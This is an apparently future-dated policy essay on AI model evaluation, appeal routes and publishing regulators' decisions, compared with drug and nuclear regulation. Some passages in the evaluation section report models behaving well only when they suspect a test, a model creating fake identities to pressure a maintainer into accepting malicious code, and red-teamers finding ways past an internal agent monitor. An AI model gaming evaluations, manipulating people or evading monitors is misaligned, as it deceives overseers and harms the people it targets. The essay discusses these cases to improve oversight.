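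Developers then turn to softer evidence, such as asking their engineers how much AI speeds up their work. METR (2026) found in May that a survey of this kind in an Anthropic risk report was of little use for judging the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people judge such effects poorly. METR decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic later gave METR much more access, which suggests that an assessor can criticize a developer without ending the relationship, at least while the developer has a reputation for openness to protect.

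The second problem is that many published results leave out uncertainty. METR's November assessment shows how to report it. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's main index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. A regulator that saw only "about twice as fast" might base a rule on a number that could easily be wrong.

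Rare failures are harder still. If a model passes n independent tests without a single failure, the highest failure rate that is still consistent with this result, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly

3 / n.

A model that passes 300 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 1 percent. At that rate, it would fail about 10,000 times a day if it handled a million similar tasks daily. To show that the rate was below one in a million, an assessor would need about three million tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

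That last condition fails if the model can recognize a test. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, it will produce clean results however many times the assessor runs it, and the formula will be falsely reassuring. Blind test data can help with the simpler problem of developers training on the questions, but a model may still identify a new question as a test from its style alone. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, has launched a program that uses blind test data.

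More realistic tests create new dangers. Bot Mutiny reported that during a UK AI Security Institute test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The institute said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. Assessors therefore need rules for containing their experiments.

Embedded evaluators can partly avoid the recognition problem by reading records of what models did during ordinary work inside the company. They can also test the company's controls instead of the model's intentions. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several new ways past it. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected systems in use, though METR had not verified this. A successful attack is clear evidence that a monitor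 isn't secure, although this kind of exercise can't prove that one is. After a repair, the agency can send someone back to try the same attack.

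## Routes of appeal

Even a careful assessor can misjudge a model, and an official can misread a correct report. The developer then needs someone else to review the assessment or decision. The right reviewer depends on what is in dispute.

Some disputes are about science, such as whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything they couldn't get from an older model. Experts who took no part in the first decision can settle these best, ideally by running the test again. Other disputes are about procedure, such as whether the agency showed the company its evidence before acting, and a judge can settle those without scientific expertise.

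Disputes about what a statute means also belong in court. The EU's AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", and the European Commission interprets that term to include serious cybersecurity breaches. But legislators wrote the definition for finished AI systems, and its reference to "serious harm to property" may cover only physical damage, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. If the Commission fined a developer for not reporting a hack, only a court could settle whether the developer had broken the law.

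The Fable 5 restriction raised all three kinds of dispute, and Anthropic resolved them by negotiating with the officials who had imposed it.

### The FDA and the withdrawal of Makena

When the FDA turns down a drug, the company can appeal to the official one level above the person who signed the decision. The agency calls this formal dispute resolution and aims to answer each appeal within 30 days. If that official says no, the company can appeal to the next level up. It can't submit new data, because the higher official would then be judging evidence that the reviewers had never seen. The process is quick and cheap, but everyone who hears the appeal works for the agency, and a senior official may have helped shape the original decision.

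A company may also demand a formal hearing. By statute, it has 30 days after the FDA gives notice to request one, and the hearing should begin within another 90 days. Companies rarely request a hearing over a refused application, since running another trial usually gives them a better chance of approval than arguing about the old one. Hearings matter more when the FDA wants to withdraw an approval.

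Makena was an injection meant to prevent premature birth. The FDA approved it in 2011 on limited evidence, on the condition that the manufacturer complete a larger trial. The results of that trial, of about 1,700 women, came out in 2019. They showed that 11.0 percent of the women who received Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 percent of those who received a placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. In October 2020 the FDA's drug center proposed to withdraw the approval, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing. The agency agreed in August 2021, held the hearing in October 2022 and withdrew the approval in April 2023, two and a half years after the proposal.

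Makena stayed on sale throughout, so patients and insurers bore the cost of the delay. The hearing still had some value. The manufacturer argued that the second trial had enrolled mostly lower-risk women, many of them in Russia and Ukraine, and some doctors found this persuasive. The FDA's outside advisers had voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal in 2019. At the hearing, the drug center argued one side and an official from another part of the agency presided. The advisers then voted 14 to 1 against keeping the drug on the market.

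Congress decided that the process was too slow. In December 2022 it replaced the hearing for conditionally approved drugs with a written explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate, a written appeal and public comment. An AI statute could start with a similar procedure.

### New reviewers at the European Medicines Agency

The European Medicines Agency offers a second opinion with firmer deadlines. Two members of its scientific committee, called rapporteurs, lead the review of each drug. After a negative opinion, the company has 15 days to request a re-examination and 60 days from the opinion to explain its grounds. The committee then appoints two new rapporteurs and has another 60 days to decide, again without considering new data.

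In July 2024 the European Medicines Agency's human medicines committee rejected lecanemab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it could cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. In November, after a re-examination, it recommended the drug for a narrower group that excluded patients with two copies of a gene variant that raises this risk. An AI developer might likewise win permission on appeal to release a model to fewer users, or with one capability switched off.

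However, the whole committee votes both times, and its members may be reluctant to admit a mistake. A court may also object to the choice of experts. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a refusal to approve a drug for alcohol dependence, partly because the agency had consulted a temporary expert group for the re-examination instead of its standing one. An AI agency with a few dozen specialists might struggle to find even two who had not worked on the model, so it would need outside reviewers on call.

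### Licensing boards at the NRC

A dispute over a US nuclear licence traditionally goes to a board of three, usually one lawyer and two scientists or engineers. This mix suits cases in which law and science are hard to separate. Staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appear before the board as a party. The boards have sometimes shown independence. In 2010, one refused to let the Energy Department withdraw its application for the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository, although the administration wanted to abandon the project.

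The losing side has 25 days to ask the commissioners for review, and then 60 days from the commissioners' final decision to go to a federal court of appeals. These limits are long-standing, but the commission was rewriting many of its rules in 2026.

The Constitution limits Congress's ability to give such a board the final decision on an AI model. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Senate-confirmed official must be able to review the decisions of patent judges, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints. An AI appeal panel could therefore probably make final decisions only if the president appointed its members and the Senate confirmed them. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss them too. It would be simpler to let the agency's head overrule the panel, but only in a published decision that answers the panel's reasons.

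### The ladder proposed for an AI self-regulatory body

Thomas describes enforcement as the least developed part of the proposals for a self-regulatory organization, few of which explain what happens when a developer disputes a finding. Under Thomas's plan, the developer and the organization would first try to agree on a repair. If they failed, the organization would formally adjudicate the dispute. The developer could then appeal to the organization's board, then to the government supervisor and finally to a federal court.

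Starting with a settlement makes sense because most developers would rather fix a safeguard than fight over it. But Thomas sets no time limits. Even at 30 days each, the five stages would take five months. The board would also include people from rival companies. They should not vote on such appeals because they might gain from keeping a competitor's model off the market.

| Route | Who hears the case first | Main time limits | Next step |
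|---|---|---|---|
| FDA dispute resolution | The next official up | Answer within 30 days at each level (a target) | Higher officials |
| FDA hearing on a refused drug | A presiding officer | 30 days to ask, hearing within another 90 | Court of appeals, within 60 days of the final order |
| European re-examination | The same committee with new rapporteurs | 60 days for the grounds, 60 to decide | European Commission decision, then the EU's General Court within about two months |
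| NRC licensing | A three-member board | 60 days to request a hearing, 25 to appeal to the commissioners | Court of appeals, within 60 days |
| Thomas's AI body | Staff, in settlement talks | None | Adjudication, board, supervisor, federal court |

### How closely US courts look

American courts usually defer to agencies on scientific questions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption, for licensing purposes, that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no harmful radiation. Nobody could prove the assumption, but the Court held that judges must be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. It repeated the point in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about a railway in Utah. A developer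 would therefore seldom persuade a court that its model was safer than the agency thought, and a citizens' group would find it just as hard to argue that a model was more dangerous.

An AI agency would often change its position as tests improved, and it would still have to explain each change. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), e-cigarette makers complained that the FDA had asked for one kind of evidence and then rejected their applications for lacking another. The Supreme Court found that the FDA had stayed close enough to its earlier guidance, but confirmed that an agency changing its position must acknowledge the change, give good reasons and consider who relied on the old policy.

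Since *Loper Bright*, courts have deferred much less to agencies about what a statute means, though Congress can still leave choices to an agency by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". If a law let officials suspend a model that presents an "imminent" risk, a judge would decide whether a danger six months away can count as imminent, but the agency would have more room to decide whether the evidence about a particular model shows such a danger. Congress could prevent a lot of litigation by defining "imminent" in the statute.

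Fines raise a separate problem because they may require a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties, so the agency can't impose them through its in-house judges. Appeals courts disagreed in 2025 about whether the same reasoning stopped the Federal Communications Commission from fining phone companies over customers' location data, and the Supreme Court took up the question in 2026. An AI agency could avoid the issue by suing for its fines in federal court. An order to suspend a model probably wouldn't need a jury, because it is meant to prevent harm rather than punish.

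### Article 101 and the EU's courts

Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission may fine developers that intentionally or negligently break the rules for general-purpose models. It may also fine those that withhold information, refuse access to a model or ignore an order. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond.

The EU's courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over these fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase one. Their power over other decisions is narrower. If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a model, judges would review whether the order was lawful, and on complex technical questions they generally look only for obvious errors. A developer can therefore get a fresh decision on a fine but probably not on the withdrawal of its model, even though withdrawal could cost it far more.

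A challenge goes to the General Court and then, on points of law only, to the Court of Justice. The process can take many years. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in a competition case in 2009, and the courts did not finally confirm that the fine was invalid until 2024. The General Court can move faster. In 2024 it rejected a challenge by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to its designation under digital competition rules, eight months after the company filed the case. The Commission's decision normally stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it.

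### Who else may appeal

If only developers can appeal, officials will learn that a refusal may lead to a lawsuit and an approval never will. People whom a model might harm therefore need a way to contest an approval.

Under the NRC's traditional rules, a person who wants to intervene in a licensing case must show a personal interest and raise at least one specific objection, supported by facts or expert opinion. Living within 50 miles of a power reactor is normally enough to show the interest. This distance rule is hard to apply to frontier AI, because a model that helped someone start a pandemic would endanger everyone about equally, wherever they lived.

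Intervening matters because it can allow a critic to challenge an agency's decision in court. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the state and a landowner, Fasken Land and Minerals, challenged a license for a private company to store nuclear waste in West Texas. Texas had sent the NRC comments but had not tried to intervene. Fasken had tried, but the NRC had refused. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither was a party to the licensing case, so neither could challenge the license in court. Fasken could contest only the refusal to let it intervene, which it had already done without success. An agency with strict rules on intervention can therefore keep most critics of its approvals out of court.

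The FDA has a more open route, in which anyone may file a citizen petition asking it to change a decision. The agency is supposed to respond within 180 days, but it may reply only that it needs more time. Doctors' groups petitioned in 2002 against the approval of the abortion pill mifepristone and waited until 2016 for an answer. When they and others later sued over the drug, the Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that they had no standing, because they neither prescribed nor used it. Petitions can succeed, however. One filed in 2001 led to the 2013 order that lifted age limits on emergency contraception.

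Companies also use petitions against each other. The legal scholars Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti found in 2016 that brand-name drugmakers filed most of the petitions against pending generic drugs, and that the FDA rejected about nine in ten of them. An AI agency could expect similar petitions from developers trying to delay a rival. It could require petitioners to disclose who is paying them, and it could let a petition delay a release only if an independent panel finds the evidence serious.

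Other businesses may want to contest a refusal. In *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor* (2025), the Supreme Court let retailers sue over the FDA's rejection of an e-cigarette they wanted to sell, because the tobacco statute allows a challenge by anyone "adversely affected". The same wording in an AI law might let a hospital or bank contest the loss of a model it depended on. Congress could extend this right to public-interest groups, but federal courts would still require them to show a concrete injury.

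### Acting first and hearing the company later

Most regulators can act before a hearing if the danger is urgent. US drug law lets the health secretary suspend an approval immediately when a drug poses an "imminent hazard" to public health. A secretary has used this power only once, in 1977, against the diabetes drug phenformin, and still gave doctors about 90 days to move patients to other treatments.

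The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make an order take effect immediately. The company may then ask a licensing board to lift the order by arguing that it rests on mere suspicion or error instead of adequate evidence. A board can decide this narrow question well before it decides the whole case, and an AI statute should include a similar procedure.

Otherwise the company has to ask a court for a stay. Judges consider whether the company is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would harm others and what the public interest requires. Anthropic asked for a stay in 2026, in a dispute that began before Fable 5. It had refused to let the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On March 3, Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain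 risk, which barred it from the department's contracts. The statute normally requires notice and a chance to respond beforehand, but allows a delay when national security is urgently at stake, as the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains.

Anthropic went to court six days later and soon asked for a stay. The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8. It accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". It gave more weight to the burden of making the military keep an unwanted supplier during a conflict. The judges agreed to expedite the case, but the ruling came on September 25, 200 days after the petition, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

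By then a court in California had reached the opposite result about a parallel designation under a narrower statute, blocking it in the spring and striking it down in August. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a factual mistake at the center of the government's case. A Pentagon memo had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, but the company had no access to models once the military had deployed them, and the government produced no evidence that it did. Judge Rita Lin concluded that Anthropic could easily have cleared this up if anyone had asked before the designation.

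The D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic, whatever its motives, could still influence how each new version of Claude behaved. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the statute covered only deliberate subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. The majority also held that any failure to give earlier notice was harmless, because the Pentagon had later sent Anthropic its evidence, considered the reply and kept to its decision (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

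This ruling gives officials little incentive to listen before they decide, because a failed request for reconsideration can make up for the missing notice. An official who has publicly announced a decision is unlikely to reverse it. Another panel of the same court had been stricter in August, after the Pentagon listed Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, as a military company. Writing for that panel in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it before the decision. The government could postpone this only by showing a particular need, and the judges refused to assume that an answer would have changed nothing.

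On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear its case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request. The case concerns what the government buys, and courts usually give the government more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, so a developer barred from selling a model to anyone might have a better chance of a stay.

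Winning an appeal on procedural grounds may not bring quick relief. Judge Lin noted that the D.C. Circuit had sent Hesai's designation back to the Pentagon without canceling it. An AI developer could likewise prove that the agency had wrongly denied it a hearing and still have to keep its model off the market while the agency held one.

Waiting hurt patients in the Makena case and the company in Anthropic's. Neither rule suits every AI model. If the feared harm is catastrophic and irreversible, the order should take effect at once but lapse within weeks unless an independent panel confirms it. The July FRONTIER Act's time limits on emergency orders would reduce the damage from a mistaken order, but an order could expire long before a court rules on it, and the agency might then argue that there was nothing left to decide. In *Hesai* the judges went on with the case after the Pentagon had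 issued a new list, because the old designation could still harm the company and the Pentagon might skip the hearing again. Congress could likewise let courts rule on expired AI orders.

### Secret evidence

*Hesai* builds on *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought four wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. In 2012 President Barack Obama cited national security and ordered it to sell them. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's judgment about the danger, but the D.C. Circuit held that Ralls had a constitutional right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

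The company had no right to see the classified evidence. A judge can read such material privately, but then hears only one side. In Guantánamo Bay detainee cases, lawyers with security clearances could read classified evidence in a secure room, though they could not discuss it with their clients. British courts hold closed hearings in which a cleared "special advocate" represents the excluded person. In some cases, that person must at least receive the gist of the allegations.

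In AI cases, cleared technical staff should be able to attend closed hearings along with lawyers. The mistake in the Pentagon's memo was about how Claude works, and an Anthropic engineer would have noticed it immediately. Large developers can get the necessary clearances. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the Northern District of California order. A startup could not wait that long to defend its first model, so the agency should keep a list of cleared engineers who could represent it.

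Officials may also claim more secrecy than they need. The government argued that the procurement law sometimes lets it limit what it discloses to a supplier, but it then filed its entire record on Anthropic publicly. Judge Lin found no evidence that sensitive information had kept the government from giving notice. An AI agency should have to justify to the appeal panel each passage it withholds. The panel could release a summary where the full text was too dangerous to release.

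### An appeal before the next model

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in November 2026 that Gemini 4 Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks.

| Procedure | Length | Models Google DeepMind would release meanwhile, at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| European re-examination, using its full time limits | 120 days | About 10 |
| Anthropic's expedited case, to the first ruling | 200 days | About 16 |
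| Makena, from proposal to withdrawal | 913 days | About 75 |

The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat. Some releases are smaller versions of an existing model, and a ruling about one model's safeguards may apply to the next. But a developer that won its appeal after 120 days might no longer want to sell the model.

Half of the European time limit is for the company to prepare its grounds. A developer with a finished model waiting would need far less time, so an appeal on the science could perhaps take three weeks:

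- **Day 0:** The agency sends the developer its decision, reasons, test results and transcripts.
- **Day 4:** The developer states which findings it disputes. It may also ask to release the model to a limited group of monitored users in the meantime.
- **Day 6:** A panel of reviewers who have not worked on the case rules on that request.
- **Days 6 to 16:** The panel repeats the disputed tests on a stored copy of the model.
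- **Day 18:** Both sides answer questions at a short hearing, part of it closed if necessary.
- **Day 21:** The panel publishes its decision and reasons.

At the same pace, Google DeepMind would release one or two more models in that time. If Congress then gave the losing side ten days to go to a designated court and the court 30 days to rule, the whole process would take about two months. Congress can set such a deadline, but a court that missed it would face no penalty. Judges also could not study a complicated technical record thoroughly in 30 days, so they would have to limit their review to procedure and law.

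To meet a schedule this short, the agency would need computing power in reserve, a copy of every model it tested and reviewers who already had clearances. It would have to pay for all of this even in months without an appeal. The panel should consider only the evidence behind the original decision, as in Europe, because a developer that changed its safeguards would be asking for a new review. If the panel missed its deadline, the developer could keep or gain the limited release, unless the agency had issued an emergency order.

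Three weeks would be too short for members of the public, who would not have the test results on the first day and may need to find an expert and raise money. They could have 60 days from the publication of an approval to challenge it. The model would normally stay on sale in the meantime, so the panel would need the power to restrict it quickly if the challengers produced strong evidence of danger.

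## Published decision records

Giving the public 60 days to challenge an approval achieves little unless the agency publishes a decision record that shows what it approved and why.

Courts rely on decision records most directly. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court held that judges may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. An official who held back a model over a biology test therefore couldn't defend the decision a year later by pointing to a cyberattack. A judge could check this in a confidential file, but outsiders can use the record only if it is published. Researchers can then look for errors in the statistics, and a developer can compare its case with earlier ones and object if a rival's model passed on weaker evidence. If the record includes dissents, readers can also see how close the decision was and whether a political appointee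 overruled the specialists.

### What the FDA publishes after an approval

Since 2007, US law has required the FDA to publish the "action package", its file on the decision, within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. The FDA must also publish a summary of the review within 48 hours of approval, unless the summary needs redacting. For other drugs, the 30 days start only after three people have asked for the file.

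The package contains the reports by the FDA's doctors, statisticians and chemists. The summary must describe any disagreements within the team or with the company and explain how officials resolved them. A director who disagrees with the summary must write a separate review, and managers may not alter a reviewer's report once it is final.

In June 2021 the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, although one of its two large trials had failed. Within weeks, the agency published the objections of its statisticians, who thought the evidence was too weak. The approval stood, but several large hospitals declined to use the drug and Medicare restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials.

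The FDA releases many of its records only when someone requests them. *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (Ulrich and Lurie, 2025) reports that the agency received nearly 12,000 requests in fiscal 2024. It finished 82 percent of the simple requests within the normal 20 working days but only 30 percent of the complex ones, and ended the year with a backlog of almost 4,000. An AI regulator that relied on requests would often release the reasons for its decisions after the developer had replaced the model.

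### Refusals and the companies' own accounts

When the FDA decides not to approve a drug, it explains why in a complete response letter to the company. For decades it kept these letters secret unless it later approved the drug, because it treated even the existence of an application as confidential. Companies could describe a refusal largely as they liked. As far as Ulrich and Lurie know, the agency never corrected a company that misrepresented data during a review.

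In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Peter Lurie, then an FDA official, and colleagues compared 61 refusal letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' own press releases.

| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Refusals with no press release | 11 of 61 (18%) |
| Refusals whose press release matched none of the FDA's reasons | 13 of 61 (21%) |
| FDA reasons that appeared in a press release | 93 of 687 (14%) |
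| Demands for a new clinical trial that appeared in a press release | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Higher death rates among treated patients that appeared in a press release | 1 of 7 |

In *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, two industry lawyers, Karst and Torrente (2015), objected that the study did not show how many of the 687 reasons mattered. The objection is fair for the 14 percent figure, since a letter can list many minor manufacturing flaws. It is less convincing for new trials and deaths, which any investor or patient would want to know about. The lawyers also suspected the FDA of building a case for its own policy. But *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), also by FDA staff, found the same pattern at an earlier stage, when the agency declines even to review an application. Companies disclosed 16 of 103 such letters and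 35 of the 644 reasons in them.

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing refusals, but the proposal was unsuccessful. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* reports that Scott Gottlieb, commissioner from 2017 to 2019, later said the obstacle was the staff time needed for redaction rather than the industry's objections.

In July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 complete response letters under the slogan "radical transparency". Skadden's *FDA Pivots on Publishing Complete Response Letters* (2025) notes that all of them concerned drugs the agency had since approved, and that only 22 were new to the public. The bigger change came in September, when the FDA published 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new ones promptly.

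The practice was easily disrupted. In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to stop publishing the letters, or at least to let companies see proposed redactions first. The agency suspended publication that month, then released 14 more letters in July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA plans to release more drug rejection letters*. It also planned to propose a rule in October that would give the policy a firmer legal basis (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*). On November 12, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported an apparent second pause. Marty Makary, the commissioner who had championed the policy, had left in May. Congress could avoid this instability at an AI agency by writing the duty to publish refusals into the agency's statute.

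Publication seems to have made companies more forthcoming about refusals while it lasted. Analysts described this change in BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, but nobody has yet repeated the 2015 comparison to test it.

A duty to publish refusals also has to cover applications that never reach a decision. *New drug submissions in Canada* examined 272 new drugs that Health Canada considered between late 2015 and 2022. In 11 cases, the company withdrew its application after Health Canada found flaws serious enough to prevent approval, and Health Canada generally published few or no details. An AI developer could likewise withdraw a model days before a refusal and release a slightly different version later.

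### Votes and secrecy at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC publishes more of its daily work than the FDA does. Since 1999 it has run an online library of license applications, inspection reports and correspondence with companies. On major questions, the staff send the commissioners a paper and each commissioner votes in writing, usually with comments. The agency has traditionally published the paper, the votes and the resulting instructions to staff, but the White House has since delayed the release of votes on draft rules.

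Commissioners vote on paper partly because of the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976. When enough members to make a decision meet to discuss agency business, the Act normally requires them to give a week's notice and open the meeting to the public. Exemptions cover matters such as trade secrets and classified information. Members who can't speak freely in private tend to circulate memos instead of debating. The Act applies only to agencies led by a group, so it would not cover an AI regulator with a single head.

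After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC took its website offline and restored it gradually without documents that might help terrorists. It closed the online library again in October 2004 to search for sensitive files. Some of this secrecy was sensible, since most citizens have little use for detailed plans of a plant's defenses. But in 2004 the agency also began withholding nearly all documents about two factories that made fuel for the Navy. In March 2006, about 35 liters of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at one of them, in Erwin, Tennessee, and could have started a nuclear chain reaction. The public learned of the leak more than a year later, too late for residents to request a hearing on the NRC's response.

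The NRC then reopened many of the files. As a compromise on security inspections, it publishes a cover letter stating whether inspectors found a problem but withholds the details. An AI agency could do the same for tests of a developer's defenses against theft.

### European assessment reports and trial data

The European Medicines Agency publishes an assessment report after each approval or refusal, and also explains its view of applications that companies withdrew. Committee members who disagree can attach a signed opinion. Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) contrasted this sharply with American practice at the time.

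Since October 2016 the agency has also published the clinical reports that companies submit, which lets outsiders check its reading of the evidence. It suspended most of this work in 2018 while preparing to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, and resumed it in 2023. Companies propose redactions, and the agency decides which to accept. In the first year it accepted only about a quarter of those proposed on commercial grounds, and the accepted ones affected about 0.01 percent of 1.3 million pages. In two cases in 2020, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such reports are not confidential by default, so a company has to show how releasing a particular passage would harm it.

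### What an agency may withhold

American law protects businesses more. *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) concerned a South Dakota newspaper that wanted to know how much each store took in food stamps. Lower courts had generally let an agency withhold such information only if it showed that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped this requirement. Business information is now exempt from disclosure at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. Under a 2016 amendment to the Freedom of Information Act, the agency must also reasonably foresee harm from disclosure, but judges disagree about what harm counts.

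AI developers could claim this protection for almost everything they submit. The agency's own reasoning is easier to publish because the exemption covers only information that somebody gave the government. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Commissioner Makary Promises Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters* (2025) quotes Makary making this argument about refusal letters: "the deliberations of agency scientists are not the property of the drug's sponsor". In practice, the agency's reasoning overlaps with the information developers submit, since a reviewer can hardly criticize a test without describing it. An official who reveals a trade secret without legal authority can go to prison, so cautious staff will redact too much unless the statute says what they must publish.

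Requesters and companies can both go to court over redactions. A requester can sue for a document, and a judge may read it privately before ruling. A company can sue to block a release, but only if it knows about the release in advance. The 2026 petitioner complained that the FDA gave no advance notice. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) reports that the petitioner's lawyers counted 127 letters about unapproved drugs and found at least 36 that revealed an application nobody had publicly acknowledged. The lawyers also said that four letters left sensitive clinical details visible. An AI agency could give developers a few days' notice to identify mistakes and still make the final decision itself.

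In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code, inspections and national security. This gives them several grounds for withholding the reasons for a decision, and the article does not require them to give reasons, though it does not forbid publishing them. EU competition law has a useful procedure for disputes between a company and the European Commission over what to remove from a published decision. A hearing officer who did not work on the case decides.

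Classified findings are the hardest to check because American judges rarely question a classification. President Obama's 2009 executive order forbids officials to classify information to hide a mistake or prevent embarrassment. That rule helps only if someone with a clearance can check whether officials follow it, so the appeal panel should have access to every classified finding.

### Three tiers of disclosure

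Nguyen and colleagues want secrecy rules in place before the first classified finding, because national security labels are applied more and more widely when nobody has defined their limits. The NRC's treatment of the Erwin factory supports this. The examples in the right-hand column are hypothetical.

| Tier in their proposal | Who would see it | Example from a test of hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
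| Unclassified rating | Everyone | "High capability; safeguards adequate" |
| Confidential finding | The developer and the evaluators | Which safeguard failed, and how often |
| Classified capability detail | People with clearances | How the model broke into a particular kind of system |

A decision record should include more than a rating, because readers can't judge from a rating alone whether the evidence supports it, as was the case with credit ratings before 2008. The public tier should also include the legal test, the kind of evidence used and how uncertain that evidence is. For each withheld passage, the regulator should give a reason and a date on which officials will reconsider withholding it, since a flaw that is dangerous to describe now may be harmless to describe once it is repaired.

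### Whether a record would help attackers or rivals

Even a short explanation can help attackers and spies. If the agency wrote that a model's safeguards failed when users hid requests in long documents, attackers would know where to start, even if it published no prompts. If it reported that a model was exceptionally good at hacking, spies would know which one to steal. The agency could solve part of this problem by announcing a restriction immediately but withholding the technical reason until the developer had fixed the problem. Security researchers commonly follow a similar practice, giving a software company about 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it.

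According to Dickos and Butler, the drug company argued in its petition that competitors can read for free what an applicant spent months and a lot of money to learn. The FDA had promoted this as a benefit, saying the letters would help companies avoid common mistakes. In AI safety, such learning is mostly good, because the public gains when developers avoid repeating each other's failures. But a developer that expects to share every lesson may spend less on finding problems.

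The usual reply is that an agency can publish its reasons without revealing its methods. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) found that the refusal letters of September 2025 mostly left clinical and statistical flaws visible and blacked out manufacturing details. Similarly, an AI agency could report how much a model helped novices plan a biological experiment without releasing the task or the prompts. De Mooy also argues that classification should protect technical findings but never the existence, length or outcome of a review.

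This reply works for most safety tests, but sometimes the reason can't be separated from the method, as with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November report. In such a case the agency can only disclose that material is missing, state whether its conclusion depends on that material, and give the full text to the appeal panel.

### What AI laws make public

California and New York require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and reports on new models, including summaries of their risk assessments, though incident reports stay confidential. Under these laws, the public learns a good deal about developers but very little about the officials who oversee them.

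As of December 2026, no frontier AI law required an agency to publish a reasoned decision about each model it reviewed. In US states, the attorney general has to sue to collect a fine, so the complaint and the judgment will normally be public, but a decision not to sue leaves no record. In the EU, the Commission must publish a list of the general-purpose models it considers a systemic risk, and must give a company reasons for any binding decision against it. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the Commission to publish its main enforcement decisions, but the AI Act has no matching article for general-purpose models. US federal agencies have a general duty to post final orders in cases they decide, but this did not require the White House to publish its review framework, because the framework is not an order in a case.

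The proposals are only a little better. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would have the regulator publish a catalog of developers' frameworks and a yearly report that combines their confidential filings. It does not require the regulator to publish the reasons for its own decisions. De Mooy would limit a review to a fixed set of outcomes, such as release with conditions or a delay of stated length, and require a written rationale for each. The public would get yearly statistics on the number of models reviewed, the time taken and the decisions made, plus prompt notice of any restriction and its basis. That would be a large improvement, but the public still wouldn't see the reasons for approvals, and a captured agency would do most of its damage through approvals.

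### Whether published reasons raise trust

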